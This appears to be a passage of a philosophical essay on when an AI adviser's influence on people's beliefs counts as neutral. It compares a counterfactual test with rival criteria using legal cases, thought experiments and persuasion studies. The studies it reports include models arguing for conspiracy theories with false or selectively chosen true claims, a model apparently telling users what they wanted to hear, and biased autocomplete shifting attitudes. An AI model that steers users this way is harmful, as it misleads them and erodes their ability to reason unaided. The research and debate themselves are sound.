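Christiano then described a simple version of such an attack, in which the attacker generates several remarks that a person might naturally make and sends the one that most promotes the doctrine. Each remark is unobjectionable by itself, but the errors may add up over a long conversation. Christiano expected a capable defender to notice after a few remarks that the errors kept favouring the same side.

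He conceded, however, that the defender sees only the remarks the attacker sends, not the ones the attacker discarded. The defender can tell which of two remarks is more persuasive, but may be unable to tell whether the conversation is persuasive because the attacker selected the remarks or because there are good arguments for the doctrine.

Suppose natural remarks push a listener towards or away from the doctrine by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. If the attacker always sends the most favourable of ten, the average push is about 1.54 units, or 31 units over 20 remarks. Twenty unselected remarks would rarely total more than 9 units in either direction, so a defender who knows that the average should be zero will easily detect the selection. But if the arguments for the doctrine are good, natural remarks may also average 1.54 units and produce the same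 total. To distinguish the two cases, the defender has to know how persuasive honest conversation on the subject would be.

The listener's AI could try to find out what the listener would have concluded unaided by generating its own sample of natural remarks. Christiano thought a problem would arise only when the right conclusion depends on knowledge that other people have but the listener and their AI lack, or when the listener has reasons to defer to a process that involves other people. Those conditions may be common in moral discussion, since learning from other people's experience is one of the main reasons for it.

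### Deliberative polls as a stand-in

Researchers can avoid predicting ideal deliberation by comparing an aid's effects with those of a real process they consider good. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post for the Cosmos Institute, use deliberative polls as the comparison. In these polls, a random sample of citizens rate policy proposals from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts and rate the proposals again.

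The researchers took opinion changes from four nationally representative US polls with 2,460 participants in total. They then randomly assigned more than 4,000 other Americans to discuss one of the same topics, such as tax reform, with one of six language models, or to discuss travel with a model as a control.

People who discussed a policy topic with a model tended to change their views in the same direction as the people in the polls. The control group did not, so chatting with an AI does not by itself explain the change. The polls on US policy had also reduced the spread of opinion and the gap between the political parties, but the conversations with AI reduced neither. Dale and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the models may have been telling users what they wanted to hear.

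The agreement is some reassurance that the models did not push people toward views that balanced discussion would not have led them to. But it is weak evidence that the models were neutral by the counterfactual test, because the poll participants were themselves aided by briefings, experts and one another. The comparison also uses average shifts across topics, which can agree in direction but differ in size. If a poll moved average opinion on three proposals by +0.5, +1 and −0.5 points, and a chatbot moved it by +1.5, +3 and −1.5, the shifts would be perfectly correlated even though the chatbot had three times the effect.

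Dale and colleagues regard a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign, but they don't treat a perfect one as the goal, because a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently and a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments. They recommend using the comparison alongside other evaluations, such as tests of whether a model makes people's factual beliefs more accurate. They also assume that the polls changed opinions mainly through good influences, such as information and reflection. Choosing a stand-in therefore already involves judging which influences are legitimate.

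### A search already under way

US courts apply a test like this to some evidence. They generally exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating a defendant's constitutional rights, unless the police would inevitably have found it. The Supreme Court adopted this "inevitable discovery" rule in *Nix v. Williams* (1984), and the opinions are available on FindLaw.

On 24 December 1968, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA building in Des Moines, Iowa. Robert Williams, whom witnesses had seen leaving with a large bundle, surrendered two days later in Davenport, 160 miles east. The police promised his lawyer not to question him on the drive back to Des Moines. On the way, a detective appealed to him to help the girl's parents give her a Christian burial, and Williams eventually led the officers to her body. The Supreme Court later held that this appeal amounted to interrogation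 and violated his right to a lawyer.

Meanwhile, 200 volunteers had been searching since about ten that morning. The officer in charge had divided maps of two counties into grids and told the teams to check every road, ditch and culvert. He suspended the search at about three in the afternoon, when Williams seemed likely to cooperate. One team was then two and a half miles from the body, which lay beside a culvert just inside the next county. The officer testified that he already had a map of that county and would have searched it the same way. According to testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find the body. The trial court found that freezing weather would have kept it in essentially the same condition.

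The Court ruled that the evidence of the body was admissible. The prosecution had to show that the police would more likely than not have found the body lawfully (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). It did not have to show that the detective had acted in good faith. The aim was to leave the prosecution in the position it would have been in without the violation.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, accepted the exception but dissented on the standard of proof. Under the related "independent source" rule, the police have actually obtained the evidence by lawful means. Inevitable discovery requires a finding about something that never happened, so Brennan wanted the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. Justice Stevens thought the lower standard was enough because both sides could examine objective evidence about the search. He considered it essential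 that the search was already under way and would soon have found the body in the natural course of events. Farb notes in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* that courts still have to decide disputes about both rules.

The same kind of evidence can support claims about reasoning. Suppose Cole was working through his series in order and had reached x = 250 when a friend gave him the factors. His notes would show that he was 37 steps from the answer at x = 287. Users can create similar evidence by writing down their current view, and what they plan to consider next, before they consult an adviser. Anyone who claims the adviser is neutral should then have to show that those plans would have led to the same conclusion, just as the prosecution had to prove that the search would have succeeded.

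The verdict on an adviser could also depend on the standard of proof. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the teacher would have chosen medical research, an adviser who recommended it passes on a preponderance of the evidence, but across many such cases that verdict would be wrong 40% of the time. The claim that the teacher would have chosen medical research would probably fail Brennan's standard.

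The analogy is weaker for long deliberation about values. The body stayed in the same place wherever the volunteers looked first, and they would have recognised it when they found it. The Court also had to project the search only a few hours ahead, whereas deliberation about values could last centuries. Someone deciding how to live doesn't know which considerations remain, and may change what they are looking for as they deliberate.

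The rule's treatment of bad faith may not carry over either. The lower court feared that the exception would tempt the police to break the law deliberately. The Supreme Court replied that an officer can rarely calculate whether a lawful search would find the same evidence. A company whose AI system predicts its users well might be able to calculate which conclusions they would reach unaided, and could then choose in advance which of them to promote without failing the test.

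## Aids that pass yet interfere, and aids that fail yet help

Suppose that in every unaided run, the retired teacher would have decided to leave their savings to medical research. A hypnotist who planted that decision in the teacher's mind would pass the counterfactual test on any reading, but most people would still say that the hypnotist had interfered.

### The hypnotist

The formula compares only answers, so it treats the hypnotised teacher the same as one who reached the same view after a year of reading and thinking. But if a newspaper later reports that the research charity has wasted its donations, the teacher who reasoned will probably reconsider, while the hypnotised one may keep the belief.

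A stricter test could rule this out by requiring the aided and unaided answers to match after any new evidence that might plausibly turn up. But a more skilled hypnotist could also plant the reasons for the belief and a normal readiness to reconsider it, and the hypnosis would then pass the stricter test too.

The hypnosis is still objectionable because the teacher never agreed to it. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), people care about what causes their preferences to change as well as what they change to. They generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by gathering knowledge or experience, whereas manipulation happens without their permission. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove a craving has given permission. The technique may be the same in both cases, and the results may match the unaided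 endpoint equally well, but the test does not consider consent.

AI systems can also lead people to a reasonable conclusion by bad means. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued against the theories and lowered average belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, but about 12% of the factual claims it made against them were false. Some of these participants would presumably have reached the same conclusion through careful research, without the false claims.

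### Arriving too early

The test allows an aid to change how fast someone reaches a conclusion, which assumes that speed does no harm. Suppose a doctor would conclude after thirty years of practice that doctors should tell dying patients how long they probably have to live. By then the doctor would also have learned to ask whether the patient wants to know, and to notice when the answer is no. Instead, an AI adviser convinces the doctor of the conclusion in their first week at work, before they have learned to do either.

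The adviser's answer matches the endpoint. But if the doctor has fifty such conversations a year and one patient in five doesn't want an estimate, up to 300 patients could hear one anyway during those thirty years.

A few painful conversations might teach the doctor the qualifications much sooner, or the doctor might never learn them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that past investment makes them persist with a failing course of action. A doctor who has defended blunt honesty for ten years may have become attached to it.

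A defender of the test could reply that the unaided answer was "yes, but ask first", so the adviser's plain "yes" never matched it. That reply makes the test harder to apply, because considered opinions about how to live have more qualifications than anyone can list. Asking about particular decisions is more practical. On the question "Should I tell this patient today?", the adviser's rule gives the wrong answer for one patient in five.

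### Effects on other questions

An aid can give the right answer to one question and change the user's mind about others. The councillor's program did this by giving a correct estimate early. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, when the model argued for or against one conspiracy theory, participants' belief in theories that nobody had mentioned moved in the same direction. Their trust in AI also rose, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale if the model had argued for the theory and by 0.37 if it had argued against it.

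Help with wording can have similar effects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an AI system that offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, although they had not asked it what to think. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and that few people realise such systems are influencing them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. With an opinionated assistant, people stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen.

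Requiring the aided and unaided answers to match on every question would rule out every aid. Someone who uses a calculator will believe they used one, for example, which they would not believe after working unaided. The test therefore has to specify which questions matter. Even a fairly short list is hard to satisfy. If an aid has an independent 1% chance of changing the user's answer to each of 200 questions, the chance that it changes none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

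### The reply that only conclusions count

Defenders of the test can accept all three cases and say that it concerns conclusions, not processes. They have a good reason to exclude processes. A pocket calculator skips the user's own steps as completely as the hypnotist does, so if neutrality required the same process, the calculator would fail, and so would nearly every aid that saves time.

Under this reply, a neutral aid can still wrong its user. Ruling out the hypnotist requires a separate rule about methods, and anyone worried about the writing assistant has to test it on questions its users never asked.

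The reply is also weakest for questions about values. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) describes a similar dispute about what makes a decision legitimate. If a majority votes to deny a minority access to education, the decision may be legitimate under a theory based only on procedure, but it will not be under one based on outcomes. In some theories that combine the two, a procedure has value as the most reliable way to get good outcomes.

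That combination works for Cole's number, because multiplying the factors shows whether they are right, whatever method produced them. But if the right answer about the teacher's savings is whatever the teacher would conclude after careful thought, the thinking gives the conclusion its authority. The defender then has to explain why it doesn't matter whether the teacher reaches the answer through the careful thought that makes it right.

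### The critic and the blind spot

Some aids fail the test because they help a reasoner see something they would never have found alone. Suppose an employer believes they judge job applications purely on merit. A critic secretly submits forty pairs of applications that are identical except for the names, and the employer rates those with foreign names almost a point lower out of ten. The results change the employer's mind, but the employer would never have noticed the difference alone, because real applications don't arrive in identical pairs.

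Language models have blind spots that researchers can measure. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models problems together with a wrong answer or a faulty solution. In one condition, the error appeared as part of the user's message. In the other, the identical error appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected as the model's own) / (share corrected as the user's).

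For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Even when the error was as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, a model might correct it for the user but fail to correct it in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find the mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that the same prompt can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

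These results overstate how much a critic would help in practice, because Tsui inserted the errors. When Tsui presented errors that the models had actually made and left uncorrected as someone else's, the models caught only 4–11%. The 14 models also did not reason at length before answering. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that rarely include corrections, whereas the examples used to train reasoning models include many.

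This critic passes the test under the same repair that let the machine that corrected Shanks's π pass. Rating identical applications differently is a slip, because it breaks the employer's own rule, and an employer who made no slips would have reached the critic's conclusion.

But some critics supply a new standard. A farmer who has never considered that a hen can be bored may decide, after talking to a critic, that boredom in animals matters. The farmer had broken no rule of their own and might never have had the idea unaided, so this critic fails even the repaired test. It is unclear whether the farmer has learned something or merely adopted the critic's values, which is the same problem that came up with Carlsmith's novel.

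### The textbook

No one could work out by thought alone how much smoking shortens life. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began a study that followed about 34,000 male British doctors. Fifty years of records showed that lifelong cigarette smokers died about ten years younger on average than men who had never smoked. A medical student can learn this from a textbook in less than a minute.

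Whether the textbook is neutral depends on what the unaided reasoner may do:

- If the student may only think, the textbook fails, because the student would never find the figure.
- If the student may run experiments, the textbook passes in principle, but the student would need half a century and thousands of people willing to take part.
- If the student may also ask other people and read their records, the textbook passes easily, since it is one of those records.

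Other results are much easier to repeat. Gregor Mendel crossed round peas with wrinkled ones and, in the second generation, counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of nearly 3 to 1. A student with a garden could get a similar ratio in two growing seasons. Reports of past events, such as who won an election, are harder to check because the events can't be repeated.

The only reading of "unaided" that excludes all outside help would also exclude most of what people know, including arithmetic. Meinard and Tsoukiàs note that advisers rely on earlier advisers, and they count Pythagoras and Aristotle among those who supported their own decisions.

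The test could be repaired by giving the unaided reasoner the same evidence as the aid provides, but not its conclusions. The textbook then passes if the student would draw the same conclusion from the data. But an adviser who presents only the convenient facts would also pass. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard version of GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. Its claims scored an average of 86 out of 100 for accuracy, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. The researchers suggest that the model misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. An unaided reasoner given the same selection of facts might go wrong in the same way.

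### Endorsing each step

Under one rival to the counterfactual test, an aid passes if the reasoner can endorse every step it takes them through. This rival excludes the hypnotist, who offers no steps, and accepts the critic, whose evidence the employer can examine. However, it also excludes the solver that settled the Pythagorean triples problem, because nobody could read all the steps in its 200-terabyte proof.

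People are not very good at spotting the steps they should reject. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one, and they thought the two were about equally unbiased. After the misled participants learned in a second conversation what had happened and saw the false claims rebutted, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. It therefore seems better to ask whether someone would still endorse a step after learning how the aid chose it.

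Kanwal and Tran assess endorsement at the end of the process. They accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they aim to govern that influence rather than guarantee neutrality. One of their constraints is that the person, judging by their final preferences, should not be too dissatisfied with how things went. A hypnotist who also implants approval of the hypnosis would satisfy this constraint, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with others, including limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs.

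### Persuasion that would work for anything

By Carlsmith's standard, persuasion is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. The hypnotist fails this standard because the same technique could have implanted a devotion to golf clubs.

The conspiracy experiments come close to a direct measurement because they used the same model to argue both sides. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

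| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of these models could move people substantially in either direction, although arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes. Instructing the models to be accurate made their persuasiveness depend much more on which side was true. GPT-5.2 went further, usually arguing against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief then fell by 14.0 points.

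If the standard is taken literally, however, a calculator also fails it. A user who doesn't know the answer to a long multiplication would believe a wrong number on the display as readily as the right one. A student would likewise have believed a textbook that wrongly said smoking shortens life by five years. These users would accept almost any answer, but they have reason to think the aid would not have given a false one. The standard works better if it depends on what the aid would have supplied rather than on what the user would have believed.

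### Tracking a truth

That change replaces Carlsmith's standard with one that requires the aid's answer to depend on the facts. This standard is natural for calculators and textbooks, but the philosopher David Enoch used a watch to show why it is hard to extend to values. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch shows it more accurately. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to charge the battery. Sobel quotes and answers this argument in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

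If the teacher's judgement is what makes an answer right, an adviser likewise has no independent answer to track. Enoch's argument is also a problem for the counterfactual test itself. Giving the teacher more time looks like charging the battery, and if neither today's judgement nor a later one is tracking anything, it is unclear why the later one should count for more.

Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions give the person accurate information about what eating each flavour would be like. Nobody has to believe that one flavour is best apart from what the person likes in order to take them.

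This suggests a more modest standard for advisers on values. An adviser can be accurate or inaccurate about what the research charity does with its money and what the nature reserve would look like in twenty years. The hypnotist gives the teacher no better understanding of either. But a true account can still mislead by leaving things out, and facts about the three causes don't determine how much weight each deserves.

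### Looking for objections

Meinard and Tsoukiàs offer a standard that addresses omissions. They call advice legitimate if it has a justification that convinces the people concerned and comes from an active search for as many and as varied counter-arguments as possible, including from outsiders. They reason that misleading arguments usually emphasize convenient points and omit the rest, so looking for what was left out makes it hard to mislead.

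Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply this to a program that computed scores to help judges. They object that the program imposed one view of fairness without any justification or discussion. Other critics usually call the program unfair, but fairness has several formal definitions, many of them incompatible.

An obvious objection is that "active search" is vague, since an adviser might look for counter-arguments for five minutes and stop. They reply that this would be a serious flaw only if the aim were a final justification. Because there are infinitely many possible counter-arguments, any justification is provisional, and the best anyone can do is find the strongest one currently available.

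This standard replaces the imagined run with something people can do. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) proposed basing advice on the judgement someone holds after carefully examining arguments and counter-arguments, and explained how to check a model of that judgement empirically. An adviser could put the case for the theatre to the teacher and see whether they still prefer medical research.

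A sufficiently persuasive adviser may be able to answer good objections as convincingly as bad ones. The conspiracy experiments make this a realistic concern, so someone other than the adviser should raise the objections and help the user judge the replies.

### The criteria compared

The table applies the test and its rivals to the cases above. The critic is the one with the paired applications. The hypnotist and the AI adviser both recommend medical research to the teacher. The column headed "Would not supply just any content" uses the revised version of Carlsmith's standard, which is based on what the aid would have supplied.

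| Aid | Would have reached it unaided | Can endorse each step | Would not supply just any content | Tracks the facts | Sought objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Pass | Only by redoing the sum | Pass | Pass | Pass if another method agrees |
| Solver | Pass with unlimited time | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass if a separate program checks the proof |
| Textbook | Depends on whether experiments are allowed | Reasoning yes, data on trust | Pass if the authors are honest | Pass if accurate | Pass if the authors answered critics |
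| Hypnotist | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Critic | Fail, unless the unaided run excludes slips | Pass | Pass | Pass | Depends on the critic |
| AI adviser | Unknown | Depends on its explanation | Depends on the model | Only for facts about the causes | Depends on who looks for them |

The hypnotist passes only the counterfactual test, which is also the only test that the critic clearly fails. A test that requires endorsing each step classifies both correctly but rules out the solver, whose result is sound.

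The rival standards at least call for evidence about the AI adviser that someone can collect now. A researcher can tell the same model to recommend the theatre and see whether it persuades people like the teacher just as easily. A fact-checker can examine what it said about the three causes, and supporters of the nature reserve can list what it left out. None of them needs to know what the teacher would eventually have concluded unaided.
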